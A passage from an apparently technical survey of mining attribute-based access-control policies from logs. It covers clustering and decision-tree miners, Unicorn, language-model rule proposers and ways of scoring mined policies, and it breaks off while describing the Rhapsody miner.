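Xu and Stoller's miner grows each rule from one log entry. *An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (Karimi, Aldairi and colleagues, 2020) starts from groups of similar entries, on the assumption that each group contains the requests covered by one rule. It forms the groups with k-modes, a clustering algorithm for categorical data, so numbers must first be converted to categories. For example, the time of a request can be replaced with "working hours" or "outside working hours".

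To write a rule for a cluster, the method compares how common each attribute value is in the cluster and in the whole log. If nurses make 30% of all logged requests and 98% of those in the cluster, the gap is 68 percentage points. With a threshold of 50 points, the rule gets the condition "job is nurse". The same comparison finds values that are unusually rare in the cluster. If a quarter of all requests have the purpose "payment" and hardly any in the cluster do, then with a threshold of 20 points the rule gets the condition "purpose is not payment". Xu and Stoller's rule language cannot express such negative conditions. The method finds constraints by counting how often two attributes have equal values.

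The thresholds can exclude conditions that matter. If nurses make 90% of the requests in a log, their share of any cluster can exceed that average by at most 10 points. A threshold above 10 points would leave "job is nurse" out of every rule, including the rule for patient charts. Karimi and colleagues choose the thresholds that give the best accuracy on held-out log entries. This helps only if the log contains enough refusals to reveal the mistake.

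Next, when two rules share more than half their elements, the method deletes one if this improves the policy. It also collects the logged requests that the policy decides wrongly and looks for patterns in them. If the policy refuses requests that were allowed in the log, the method removes surplus conditions from the most similar rule or adds a new rule. If the policy allows requests that were refused in the log, the method adds conditions.

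### Deny rules and decision trees

Karimi and colleagues list eight requirements for a practical miner, and their miner meets all but one, the ability to mine rules that deny access. Deny rules are useful for exceptions, as in "nurses may read charts, but trainees may not read psychiatric charts". *A Decision Tree Learning Approach for Mining Relationship-Based Access Control Policies* (2019) credits Iyer and Masoumzadeh (2018) with the first miner for attribute policies that contain both allow and deny rules.

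Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati put allow and deny rules into a common pool and kept only the top-ranked ones, up to a fixed number. They tried the two most common ranking criteria with four policies and three limits. In all 24 cases, the surviving rules were of a single type, because the rarer type had 3.3 to 72.7 times less support in the data. Allowed requests are rarer than denied ones in access control, so a miner built this way can produce a policy that denies every request.

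Decision trees also learn from both allowed and refused requests. A tree splits the log by one attribute at a time, and each path that ends in "allow" becomes a rule. The algorithm usually chooses splits that make the decisions within each group as uniform as possible. One measure is Gini impurity, the probability that two requests drawn at random from a group (with replacement) have different decisions.

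Suppose the clinic's log has ten requests for charts. Nursing staff made six, and the system allowed them all. Billing staff made four, and the system allowed Dev's and refused the other three. The impurity of the whole group is 0.42. Splitting by department gives the tree the rule that nursing staff may read charts, and leaves an impurity of 0 for nursing and 0.375 for billing, a weighted average of 0.15. A further split of billing staff into former nurses and others would bring the impurity down to 0. It would also turn Dev's leftover permission into a rule that former nurses may read charts, which would apply to the next nurse who moves to billing.

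*The Next 700 Policy Miners* (Cotrini, Corinzia and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2016 patent by Chari and Molloy as an example of attribute mining with decision trees. The 2019 decision-tree paper applies them to relationship-based policies, whose conditions can follow a chain of links between records, such as from a doctor to a ward to the ward's patients.

### Unicorn, a recipe for building miners

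Most miners work with a single policy language, and a change to the language can require a new algorithm. Cotrini and colleagues tried to avoid this with Unicorn, a general method that builds a miner from two inputs. The first is a logical formula that states when a policy in the language grants a permission. For roles, the formula is the condition from role mining that at least one of the user's roles contains the permission. It leaves open who holds each role and which permissions each role contains, and any way of filling in these facts is a policy.

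The second ingredient is an objective, a number for the miner to minimize. Cotrini and colleagues use the number of mismatches with the data plus a penalty for the policy's size. Without the penalty, the miner could eliminate every mismatch by giving each user a private role with exactly their permissions.

There are far too many possible policies to compare one by one, so the miner keeps a probability for each fact and updates them in turn:

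P(a fact has value b) ∝ exp(−β × the expected objective if it has value b)

Suppose the expected objective is 3 if Dev gets the nursing role and 1 if he doesn't. At β = 0.1, the probability that he gets the role is 45%, which is close to even. At β = 2, it is below 2%. Raising β a little in each round gradually turns these probabilities into yes-or-no decisions, much as MAC does in role mining. The method treats the facts as independent to keep the calculation manageable, so it does not always find the best policy.

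Cotrini and colleagues built miners for roles, attribute rules, a large part of the standard policy language XACML, and roles with limits on time and place. No miners had existed for the last two. To mine attribute rules, they used four logs that Amazon released for a 2013 competition, which contain about 7% of all possible requests. The mined policies allowed between 40% and 80% of the held-out legitimate requests, and were simpler and more precise than those of Rhapsody, a miner designed for sparse logs. The rate of wrongly allowed requests was always below 5%, partly because the researchers considered only policies below that limit.

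The Unicorn paper claims that a policy mined this way spares the administrator at least 40% of the work, though a person still has to decide about groups of requests that rarely appear in the log. The 2019 decision-tree paper is more critical of the same experiments and concludes that a Unicorn miner produces worse policies than a miner designed for the specific policy language. The two assessments are compatible, because a generic miner that comes within 5% of the best specialized one is still slightly worse in many cases.

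### Language models as miners

Large language models can also write rules from access data given as text. More and Sural (2025), in *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT on this task. They used complete access matrices instead of logs, so the input included every allowed and refused request. On matrices of 15 users by 15 resources, generated from ten rules, Gemini Pro was nearly perfect with the best prompts, while ChatGPT did so poorly that More and Sural dropped it. When an answer was clearly bad, they asked again and kept the better of the two, so the reported results are better than single attempts would give.

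Allowing deny rules confused even the stronger model. On the fullest of the small matrices, Gemini Pro's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.45.

The larger matrices used 20 rules and allowed about 10% of the requests. The table shows the results for a prompt that asked the models to reason step by step. Precision is the share of the mined policy's permissions that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct permissions that the policy grants.

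| Cells in the matrix | Flash precision | Flash recall | Pro precision | Pro recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,500 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 4,000 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.56 |

More and Sural report that the models break down at about 2,000 cells, roughly 45 users by 45 resources. For 4,000 cells, Gemini Pro's policy wrongly granted over 1,000 permissions, while the original policy granted only about 400. Flash's policy for the same size had 112 rules instead of 20. The results are erratic at smaller sizes too. These models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably handle larger tables. But Xu and Stoller's program took at most 12 seconds on any of its test problems, and it gives the same answer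 every time.

*Generation, Not Selection* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026) uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5, for the narrower task of proposing rules. The prompt contains the attribute names and a fixed sample of the log, so it does not grow with the log. A conventional program deletes every proposed rule that matches a refused request in the log. It then greedily picks from the remaining rules until they cover all the allowed requests.

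This division exists because greedy selection can only pick from the candidates it receives. If these include the rules of the smallest possible policy, a classic result guarantees that greedy selection picks at most 1 + ln m times as many rules as that policy has, where m is the number of allowed requests. This bound is loose, allowing 75 rules when the smallest policy has nine and there are 1,600 requests. If the candidates don't include those rules, the guarantee doesn't apply.

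Mining is most likely to miss rare rules. Suppose contractors may use the test environment, but the log contains only a few such requests, all from contractors in Europe with company laptops. A miner that starts from one request and deletes conditions one at a time may drop "contractor" first, because the broader rule still matches no refused request in the log. It may then have to keep "Europe" to exclude a refused request. Formal concept analysis, the method of maximal blocks from role mining, avoids this by looking for conditions that several requests share. But these requests also share the region and the laptop, so the resulting rule is too narrow. A language model can propose "contractor and test environment" from the meaning of the words.

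The researchers tested all this on two invented companies, an IT firm and a financial one, with nine rules each. Every log had 2,000 allowed and 600 refused requests, a fifth of which they held back for testing. The table gives averages over five runs, with wrong grants as a share of the refused requests that they held back:

| Source of candidate rules | IT: rules | IT: wrong grants | Finance: rules | Finance: wrong grants |
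|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 41.4 | 9.3% | 44.6 | 11.0% |
| Formal concept analysis | 14.6 | 4.8% | 11.2 | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.4 | 0.3% | 8.8 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 and concept analysis | 9.6 | 1.3% | 9.2 | 0.2% |

Each run had only 120 such refusals, so 0.3% is about one wrong grant in three runs. The model alone allowed 97.5% of the legitimate held-out requests at the financial company, and the model combined with concept analysis allowed all of them. The method based on single requests is the weakest by far, but it is simpler than the related algorithm by Xu and Stoller, which tries combinations of deletions, merges rules and uses constraints between users and resources.

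Much of the model's success came from a second round, in which it learned which proposals had failed and saw examples of the refusals they conflicted with. The share of unsafe proposals fell from 53% to 27%. The choice of model also mattered. On one of the IT logs, Claude Sonnet 5 at medium effort recovered three of the nine rules after two rounds, while Opus 5 at maximum effort recovered all nine. No model, including GPT-5.6 and two versions of Gemini, did better than concept analysis in a single round.

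Kumar and colleagues also replaced the attribute names and values with codes. Opus 5 then recovered only 33% of the rules from that IT log, down from 100%, while the conventional miners' results did not change. The codes made no difference at the financial company, where at least about 20 requests supported every rule. Real logs often have coded attributes, as Amazon's did, and the researchers recommend conventional miners for these logs.

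They stress that their filter blocks only access that the log shows was refused. In one run, a correct rule and a broader one fit the log equally well, and the broader one allowed a request that should have been refused. The filter also had 480 logged refusals to check against, and without any it would pass every proposal. The researchers who wrote the nine rules for each company also chose meaningful names, which make a limit on contractors easy to guess. At the clinic, a model that goes by job titles would probably propose giving only billing staff access to invoices, until it was shown that no rule covered the head nurse's request.

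## How mined policies are scored

A useful score for a mined policy has to combine a measure of the policy's size with a measure of how often its decisions differ from some reference. A policy with one rule for every logged request matches the log perfectly but is too long to maintain. A single rule that allows everything also covers the whole log and is about as short as a policy can be, but it denies nothing. The reference can be the log, a later part of the log or a known intended policy, and the same mined policy can score well against one and poorly against another.

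### Counting the size of a rule

The usual measure of size is weighted structural complexity, which HierarchicalMiner also uses for roles. For attribute rules, Xu and Stoller define it as:

complexity of a rule = w₁ × values in the user condition + w₂ × values in the resource condition + w₃ × operations + w₄ × constraints

A policy's complexity is the sum of the complexities of its rules. Xu and Stoller set all four weights to 1 in their 2013 experiments. With those weights, the gradebook rule, under which anyone who teaches a gradebook's course may add and read scores, has a complexity of 0 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Every element of a set in a condition is counted, so "graduate or undergraduate students in computer science whose courses include CS101 and CS102" counts as 5, with one value for the department, two for the position and two for the courses.

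Xu and Stoller justify the complexity measure by citing usability studies, which found that people manage shorter policies more easily. But the measure doesn't account for how much access a rule grants. Dropping a condition makes a rule both shorter and broader, so a miner that minimized only complexity would tend toward allowing everything.

### Putting size and errors into one number

For mining from logs, Xu and Stoller therefore add two penalties, and lower scores are better:

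Q = C + wₒ × O / U + wᵤ × F

- C is the complexity of the policy.
- O is the number of over-assignments and U is the number of users.
- F is the share of log entries that the policy would refuse, so an under-assignment counts for more if people used the permission often.
- wₒ and wᵤ are weights that the administrator chooses.

Dividing the number of over-assignments by the number of users lets an administrator keep the same weight when the organization grows, but it also makes the penalty for each over-assignment small. In an organization with 1,000 users and wₒ set to 1, removing one condition from a rule lowers complexity by 1 point. If this grants 500 permissions that nobody has used, the penalty is 500 / 1,000 = 0.5, and the score improves.

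Xu and Stoller used much higher weights, wₒ = 50c − 15, where c is the completeness of the log. For 1,000 users, the formula gives:

| Completeness of the log | wₒ | Penalty for 500 unlogged permissions | Unlogged permissions that cancel out one saved element |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 | 7.5 | 67 |
| 80% | 25 | 12.5 | 40 |
| 100% | 35 | 17.5 | 29 |

Even at the highest weight, the score accepts a shorter rule at the price of 28 extra permissions, whatever those permissions are.

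The gradebook example shows how much the number of users affects a policy's score. A policy that grants exactly the three logged permissions needs two rules, one that lets anyone who teaches the course add scores (complexity 3) and one that lets faculty who teach it read them (complexity 4), so it scores 7. The single broad rule has a complexity of 4 and one over-assignment, the teaching assistant's permission to read scores. Xu and Stoller's handwritten university policy has 22 users, so the broad rule scores 4 + wₒ / 22. That is better than the exact policy's score whenever wₒ is below 66, and their formula for wₒ never gives a value above 35. However, the rule score that guides their algorithm was better for the narrower faculty rule when the log was 75% complete.

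The penalty for under-assignments can be too small. F cannot exceed 1, so with wᵤ = 1, a policy with no rules scores 1, which is better than the gradebook rule. The weight has to be larger than the complexity of a good policy, and an administrator doesn't know that complexity in advance. Even with a large enough weight, dropping a rare permission barely raises the score. With wᵤ = 1,000, dropping one that appears once in 100,000 log entries adds 0.01.

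### Error rates for access decisions

Many researchers report a mined policy's size and errors separately, using error rates from machine learning. Every possible request falls into one of four groups: the mined policy and the reference both allow it (TP, true positive), only the mined policy allows it (FP, false positive), only the reference allows it (FN, false negative), or neither does (TN, true negative). When the reference is the intended policy, false positives are requests the mined policy wrongly allows, and false negatives are those it wrongly denies.

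The table shows the standard measures for the policy mined from the clinic's log in the first example, which has four employees and three permissions.

| Measure | Formula | Against the intended policy | Against the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 5/6 = 0.83 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 1/6 = 0.17 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 5/6 = 0.83 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
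| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all requests | 10/12 = 0.83 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| Similarity | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 5/7 = 0.71 | 4/8 = 0.50 |

A policy that only copied the log would score perfectly in the last column, even though it makes as many mistakes as the mined policy.

Xu and Stoller compared mined policies with the originals using similarity, a stricter version of F1. A similarity of s corresponds to an F1 of 2s / (1 + s), so their similarity of 0.85 on the hardest tests is equivalent to an F1 of 0.92. A miner with an F1 of 0.90 therefore scores below theirs, even though 0.90 is higher than 0.85.

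Mined policies are also scored on *syntactic* similarity, which compares the text of the rules rather than the permissions they grant. Two policies that grant the same permissions to all current users can still grant different ones to a new hire. In the 2013 tests, the miner left out the condition "the resource is an item in a health record" from four hospital rules. The omission changed no permissions, because only such items had the topic that the rules also required, but it could have if the hospital had later given topics to other documents. Syntactic similarity stayed above 0.91 for the four handwritten policies when the log was at least 60% complete.

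No single figure can replace the two error rates. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati found designs that do well on one kind of error and badly on the other.

### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose an organization allowed 95% of 10,000 logged requests. A policy that allows everything has an accuracy of 95%, even though it grants all 500 requests that the organization refused. Its F1 score is also high, at 0.97, because F1 ignores true negatives. Of these three measures, only the false positive rate, at 100%, reveals the problem.

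Amazon's log from a Kaggle competition has about 30,000 allowed requests and 1,897 refused ones, so about 94% were allowed. Karimi and colleagues report that their clustering miner scored 94% accuracy and 97% F1 on this log. A policy that allowed every request would get the same scores. Their policy may be better than that, but we can't tell from these figures. Rhapsody, the miner for sparse logs, scored 84% and 91% in their comparison. These scores are worse than those of a policy that allowed everything, but they don't show that Rhapsody's policy was less safe.

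Karimi and colleagues warn that accuracy is misleading on unbalanced logs, and their definitions correct for this by weighting allowed and refused requests equally. The allow-everything policy would then have an accuracy of 50%. But an accuracy of 94% and an F1 of 97% cannot occur together under those definitions, so the published figures apparently come from plain counts.

A policy that refuses every request can have high accuracy on a full access matrix, as it can on the mostly empty tables in role mining. More and Sural gave language models a matrix of 225 cells, 29 of them allowed. When the prompt permitted deny rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a policy with an accuracy of 0.87 and a precision of 0.00. Refusing every request gives the same accuracy, since 196 of the 225 cells are refusals. More and Sural add that small differences in accuracy matter on large matrices. With 10,000 cells,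 one percentage point means 100 wrong decisions, each of which someone has to fix with an exception.

Combining F1 with policy size can also hide a weak result. Karimi and colleagues define a policy's quality as the harmonic mean of its F1 and its relative reduction in complexity, compared with a policy that has one rule per allowed request. Their hardest policy is for project management and includes negative conditions. Its log has 960,000 allowed requests, so any policy of sensible length reduces the complexity by more than 99.9%. The size term is therefore about 1, and the quality depends almost entirely on F1 but is higher. The mined policy had an accuracy of 88%, an F1 of 0.46 and a quality of 0.63, which they call acceptable given how complex the data are.

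### Scoring a policy by what people do next

Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, treat a policy as a prediction of which permissions people will need. They mine a policy from an observation period, usually 30 days, and score it on the period right after, as if the organization had deployed it. They move both periods forward through the log and average the results. Randomly splitting the log, as many studies do, would let the miner learn from events that happened after the ones it has to predict. An employee who changes jobs halfway through the log would then be easy to handle, because the miner's data would already include the new job.

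They score the two kinds of error separately:

- *Under-privilege* is measured by the true positive rate, the share of events in the later period that the policy allows. Each event counts, so an action performed 1,000 times weighs 1,000 times as much as one performed once.
- *Over-privilege* is measured by the false positive rate. The denominator is every valid combination of attribute values that nobody used in the later period, and the numerator is the number of those that the policy allows.

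Sanders and Yue reject precision because it mixes counts that differ in scale. True positives depend on how many events the log holds, while false positives depend on how many combinations are possible, which can be billions.

The miner turns combinations of attribute values that occur often in the log into candidate rules. It scores each candidate by the share of the remaining log entries it covers, plus a weight ω times the share of all possible combinations that it does not grant needlessly. It adds the best candidate to the policy, removes the entries that rule covers, and repeats until no entries are left. Both shares lie between 0 and 1, so ω means the same thing regardless of the size of the log or the number of combinations.

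The data came from a software company that used 77 Amazon Web Services products. After Sanders and Yue removed program-generated events, the log held 4.7 million events from 38 users over 16 months. They cut its 1,748 attributes to either 15, which gave 510 million valid combinations, or 40, which gave between 1.5 and 8.6 billion. After consulting the company's administrators, they also replaced internet addresses with states and countries.

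They compared their miner with a simple role-based method that grants whatever permissions people used during the observation period. They varied ω for the miner and the length of the observation period for the role-based method, then plotted each method's true positive rate against its false positive rate. The area under the curve was 0.9973 for the miner and 0.9269 for the role-based method, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. Attribute rules mined from 30 days of data allowed more of the later events than roles built from 120 days, and granted fewer unused combinations than roles built from three days.

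They also tried other ways of scoring candidate rules in their own miner. Xu and Stoller's rule score reached 0.9922 as published and 0.9983 as implemented in Xu and Stoller's program, which uses a different denominator for over-assignments. Sanders and Yue's score reached 0.9993. These differences are small compared with what the measure leaves out.

Even when the area is near 1, a policy can allow a lot of unused access. At ω = 1/10, the false positive rate was 0.05. With 510 million combinations, that is about 25 million that the policy allowed and nobody used in the later period. Even if each of the 4.7 million events in the log had been a different combination, fewer than one in six of the allowed combinations would have been used. Many of the unused combinations differ only in details such as the user's location or browser, so there are fewer than 25 million separate dangers. Counting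 them separately also explains part of the advantage over roles, since a role's permission applies from every location and counts as over-privilege in each.

Weighting by frequency means that refusing rare but necessary actions barely lowers the score. In the first month, 17 active users averaged about 9,100 actions each. If each of them had one task they did once a month, and the policy refused it, the true positive rate would fall by only about 0.0001, even though their managers would notice the refusals.

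The company's old policy allowed everything, which is unusual. The log therefore shows what people tried to do, uninterrupted by refusals, so no unfinished account like Ben's could distort it. But the scoring counts every action anyone took as a need. If an employee read a customer's data out of curiosity, a policy that would have blocked this is penalized for under-privilege. A permission that an employee needs once a year counts as over-privilege in almost every period.

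### The test data

Sanders and Yue's log came from a private company, and most researchers have to rely on a small set of public data:

| Data | Users | Size | Known intended policy | Real requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Stoller's university, hospital and project policies | 19–22 | 9–11 rules each | yes | no |
| *ABAC Lab*, workforce management | 353 | 28 rules, 15,858 permissions | yes | no |
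| *ABAC Lab*, electronic documents | 500 | 25 rules, 32,961 permissions | yes | no |
| Amazon log from Kaggle | over 12,000 | about 32,000 requests | no | yes |
| Amazon log from the UCI repository | over 36,000 | 27,000 permissions | no | yes |

The handwritten policies are small enough to read in a few minutes. Xu and Stoller also wrote a program that adds users and resources to them, and another that generates entire policies at random. Random policies tend to be needlessly complicated. The mined versions of them granted almost exactly the same permissions and were 17% less complex.

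Results on "the healthcare policy" from two papers may concern different policies. The healthcare policy had nine rules and 51 permissions in Xu and Stoller's 2013 paper but has six rules and 43 permissions in *ABAC Lab*. The project policy had 11 rules in the earlier paper and has five in the later one.

The two larger policies in *ABAC Lab* are based on written descriptions of what real companies required of their software. The researchers translated these descriptions into attribute rules, leaving out conditions on time. Companies would not share their user and resource data, even anonymized, so the researchers generated it with a program, which makes the data less realistic than the policies.

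The Amazon logs have the opposite problem. They come without a set of rules, so *ABAC Lab* leaves them out. The Kaggle log describes each resource only by a number. In the UCI data, some users with identical attributes have different permissions, which limits the score of any miner that decides by attributes alone. Karimi and colleagues used only the eight most requested of the UCI log's 27,000 permissions.

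Researchers also make logs sparse in different ways. Karimi and colleagues listed every possible request, up to 5.9 million for one policy, and drew 0.1% of them at random. A random sample keeps about the same share of rare requests as of common ones, whereas a real log is more likely to miss the rare ones. Xu and Stoller's shortened logs are closer to real use because they mostly keep the frequently used permissions.

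Some studies report how much of the log a mined policy covers but not its over-assignments. Kumar and colleagues, for example, in their work on policies that managers can read, report running times and coverage of 97% to 100% of the log on five benchmark sets. In a separate comparison of methods on logs of up to 10,000 entries, their miner returned only two rules for the longest log, while the policies they had written for their tests had up to 12. Those two rules could be well chosen or far too broad, and coverage would be the same in either case.

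### Error rates without a known intended policy

None of these data sets pairs real requests with a known intended policy. Xu and Stoller wrote in 2014 that they were eager to test on real logs, and in 2026 Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati still describe real policies and logs as rarely public. Every published error rate therefore measures either how well a miner recovers an invented policy from a log that the researchers' own program produced, or how well the mined policy agrees with the past decisions or past use in a real log, including any mistakes.

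Suppose a log contains 1,000 different allowed permissions, 50 of which the organization should never have granted, and a mined policy allows 950 of the 1,000. Its recall against the log is 95%, whichever 50 it drops. If it drops the 50 improper permissions, it is correct on all 1,000. If it keeps all 50, it wrongly refuses 50 of the 950 proper permissions and wrongly grants the 50 improper ones, but nothing in the log distinguishes this case from the first.

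For permissions outside the log, there isn't even a range. If a log covers less than 10% of possible requests, over 90% of the mined policy's decisions can't be checked against it. Rhapsody's two measures for sparse logs, reliability and universal cross-validation, try to estimate the risk from the existing entries. A false positive rate from held-out log entries covers only requests that the system refused, and people seldom request things they know they can't have. The rate therefore usually misses dangerous wrong grants, such as Dev's permission to approve refunds, because nobody has tried to use them yet.

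## Learning from logs that record almost only allowed requests

Employees mostly request access that they expect to get. Access logs therefore contain few refusals and no entry for most possible requests. Cotrini Jimenez worked with three real logs, two from Amazon and one from a computer lab at ETH Zurich. Each contained less than 10% of all possible requests, and the systems had allowed roughly 95% or more of the logged requests. At the lab, fewer than 1% of the students had ever requested access.

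A missing entry can have several causes, which all look the same in the log. The organization may forbid the access, as the clinic forbids Dev to approve refunds. It may have no objection, but nobody needs the access, so least privilege still calls for refusing it. Somebody may need the access later, like Ana with her invoices early in the quarter. Or somebody may need it now but have stopped trying because they know the system refuses such requests.

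### What positive examples can settle

In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied how a learner could work out a language from only correct sentences. He treated a language as a set of sentences, so the problem is similar to working out a policy, which is a set of permitted requests. The learner sees one sentence at a time and guesses the whole language after each. Every sentence in the language eventually appears. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes.

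For some collections of languages, no learner can identify every language from example sentences alone. Suppose the collection contains one infinite language and all its finite subsets. A teacher repeats one sentence until the learner guesses the language that contains only that sentence, then adds a second sentence and repeats both until the learner guesses the two-sentence language, and so on. A learner that can identify every finite language must eventually make each of these guesses. But if the teacher continues forever and eventually presents every sentence in the infinite language, the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on that language.

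*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) attributes the difficulty to over-generalization. If a guess contains the whole language plus some incorrect sentences, no correct sentence will ever contradict it, whereas a guess that is too narrow fails as soon as a correct sentence outside it appears.

Gold also proved that a learner can identify any finite language by always guessing that it contains exactly the sentences seen so far. The equivalent in access control is a policy that permits exactly the allowed requests in the log. This policy becomes correct once everyone has used every permission they should have, which could take years, and it never covers a new employee. Rules do cover people and files that don't exist yet, so the set of requests they permit has no fixed limit, and Gold's negative result is more relevant.

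Learning also works if the list of candidates is finite. The learner guesses the narrowest candidate that contains every example so far, and moves to a broader one when an example doesn't fit. This is a theoretical argument for starting with little access and widening it on demand, but it assumes that correct examples keep arriving whatever the learner currently guesses. In a deployed access system, the guess is the policy, so the system refuses legitimate requests outside it, and the log records them as negative examples unless somebody corrects the decisions.

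*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves that an algorithm can produce new correct sentences for every countable collection of languages, even where it cannot identify the language. This is of limited help for access control, because a generator can choose which sentences to produce and avoid doubtful ones, while an access system has to decide every request it receives.

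### Assumptions about what the log misses

Statistical methods rely on an assumption about how examples get recorded instead of a guarantee of eventual success. In learning from positive and unlabeled data, or PU learning, the learner has some examples known to be positive, here the allowed requests, and many others that could be positive or negative. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, though a patient may have others.

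For requests with attributes x, let:

- p(x) be the probability that the organization intends to allow the request
- e(x) be the probability that the log records the request, if the organization intends to allow it
- g(x) be the probability that the log records the request as allowed

Then, as *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) derives:

g(x) = e(x) × p(x)

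This holds only if the log never records a forbidden request as allowed, so it fails if the log contains past misuse. Even without misuse, a miner can estimate g from the log but can't separate its two factors. If 6% of the possible requests of some kind appear in the log, the organization may permit all of them and the log may have recorded 6%, or the organization may permit only 6% and the log may have recorded every one.

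Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, state that no progress is possible without some assumption about which positives get a label. They assume that every positive example has the same chance c of being labeled, or is "selected completely at random". Then e(x) is always c, and p(x) = g(x) / c. They estimate c by averaging g over examples known to be positive. In an illustration with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, they labeled 20% of the positives and estimated c as 0.1928 from 20 labeled examples.

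An access log doesn't meet this assumption, because how often people use a permission depends on the task. Suppose a hospital ward lets all 20 of its nurses read charts and open the emergency drug cabinet. In one month, 18 of them read charts and one opens the cabinet. The log shows 19 of the 40 permissions, so c is 0.475. Dividing by this single rate gives a probability of 0.05 / 0.475 = 0.11 that a nurse may open the cabinet, when it should be 1. For charts, the result is 0.9 / 0.475 = 1.89, which is too large to be a probability.

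The implemented policy causes a worse violation. If the system wrongly refuses a permission, as it refused Ben's request for a chart, the log cannot record that permission as allowed. The log is therefore least informative about the permissions that a new policy would need to add.

*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) presents a statistical test for the assumption. The test generates artificial labels that satisfy the assumption and checks whether the real labels look different. An analyst could run it on a log, but rejecting the assumption doesn't reveal the true recording rates.

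*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) lets the recording rate vary with the attributes. If the true rates are known, weighting the recorded requests corrects for the missing ones and gives an unbiased estimate of a classifier's error. For example, if an auditor needs a file once a year, in a random month, the request has a 1 in 12 chance of appearing in a one-month log, so each one that appears counts as 12 requests.

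An administrator may know the rates for a few scheduled tasks. The other rates have to be estimated from the data, which Bekker and colleagues note is impossible if every example can have its own rate. They therefore assume that the recording rate depends on fewer attributes than the classification does. In an organization, this would mean something like assuming that job titles affect what people may do but not how often they do it, which is rarely true. *PUe* (2026) estimates the rates with a regularized neural network, which is more flexible but still subject to the same ambiguity.

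If the estimated recording rate c is too low, the model overestimates how common positives are, which in access control leads to wrong grants. Bekker and colleagues also observe that the usual assumptions for estimating c all attribute as many missing labels as possible to a low recording rate. This is sensible for undiagnosed diseases, but for permissions it means treating a missing entry as allowed wherever the data are consistent with that, which is the reverse of least privilege. Weighting also can't help a group with no entries, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero.

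### Forty-eight users and one permission

Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin (2018), in *Mining ABAC Rules from Sparse Logs*, took a different approach and looked for groups within a rule that have no evidence of their own. Cotrini Jimenez explains it with an invented organization of 48 users and a single permission. Users have two attributes, country and job:

| Group | Users | Allowed in the log | Intended policy |
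|---|---|---|---|
| French engineers | 4 | 4 | allow |
| French managers | 4 | 4 | allow |
| French secretaries | 4 | 4 | allow |
| French technicians | 4 | 0 | refuse |
| US engineers | 8 | 4 | allow |
| Other US users | 24 | 0 | allow secretaries only |

The implemented policy allows all French users. It also allows four US engineers, who got exceptions after complaining that the system had refused them. No French technician or US secretary has ever requested access.

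The *confidence* of a rule is the share of the requests it covers that the log shows as allowed:

confidence = logged allowed requests that the rule covers / all possible requests that the rule covers

The rule "all French users" has a confidence of 12/16 = 0.75, and "all engineers" has 8/12 = 0.67. The French rule therefore scores higher than the correct rule for engineers, even though it wrongly gives technicians access.

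Other standard measures also rank the French rule higher. Weighted relative accuracy, for example, multiplies the share of users that a rule covers by the rule's confidence minus the overall share of allowed requests, which is 16/48 here. The French rule scores 0.14 and the engineer rule 0.08. Cotrini Jimenez reports that two existing algorithms, APRIORI-SD and APRIORI-C, mine the French rule even if the log shows that the system refused all four technicians.

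A *refinement* is a rule with extra conditions, such as "French users who are technicians". Cotrini Jimenez calls a rule *overly permissive* if one of its refinements covers at least T possible requests but has a confidence below K. The administrator chooses both numbers. The *reliability* of a rule is the lowest confidence among the rule itself and all its refinements that cover at least T requests. With T = 4, the two rules compare as follows:

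| Rule | Confidence | Confidence of refinements | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All French users | 0.75 | engineers 1, managers 1, secretaries 1, technicians 0 | 0 |
| All engineers | 0.67 | French 1, US 0.5 | 0.5 |

Reliability ranks the two rules in the opposite order. At a threshold of K = 0.3, which is close to the overall share of allowed requests, the engineer rule passes but the French rule doesn't. In general, a rule has a reliability of at least K exactly when its confidence is at least K and it is not overly permissive.

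The result depends heavily on T. With T = 5, the four technicians are too small a group to count. The French rule's reliability rises to 0.75 while the engineer rule's stays at 0.5, so the wrong rule again scores higher. The same happens if the personnel data omit job titles, because no refinement can then separate the technicians from the other French users.

A low T is also a problem because small groups often have no log entries by chance. If each permitted user has a 10% chance of appearing in the log, a group of four permitted users has no entries 66% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a group of 50. Reliability is therefore informative for large groups but not very informative for small ones.

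### Rhapsody

Rhapsody, the miner that Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin built on this measure, has three stages:

1. *Find the common rules.* List every combination of attribute conditions that covers at least T possible requests, and count how many of those requests the log shows as allowed. Adding a condition can only shrink a rule's coverage, so once a rule covers too few requests, the search can skip all its refinements.
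2. *Remove the unreliable rules.* Delete every rule whose reliability is below K, along with every rule that covers a request the log shows as refused.
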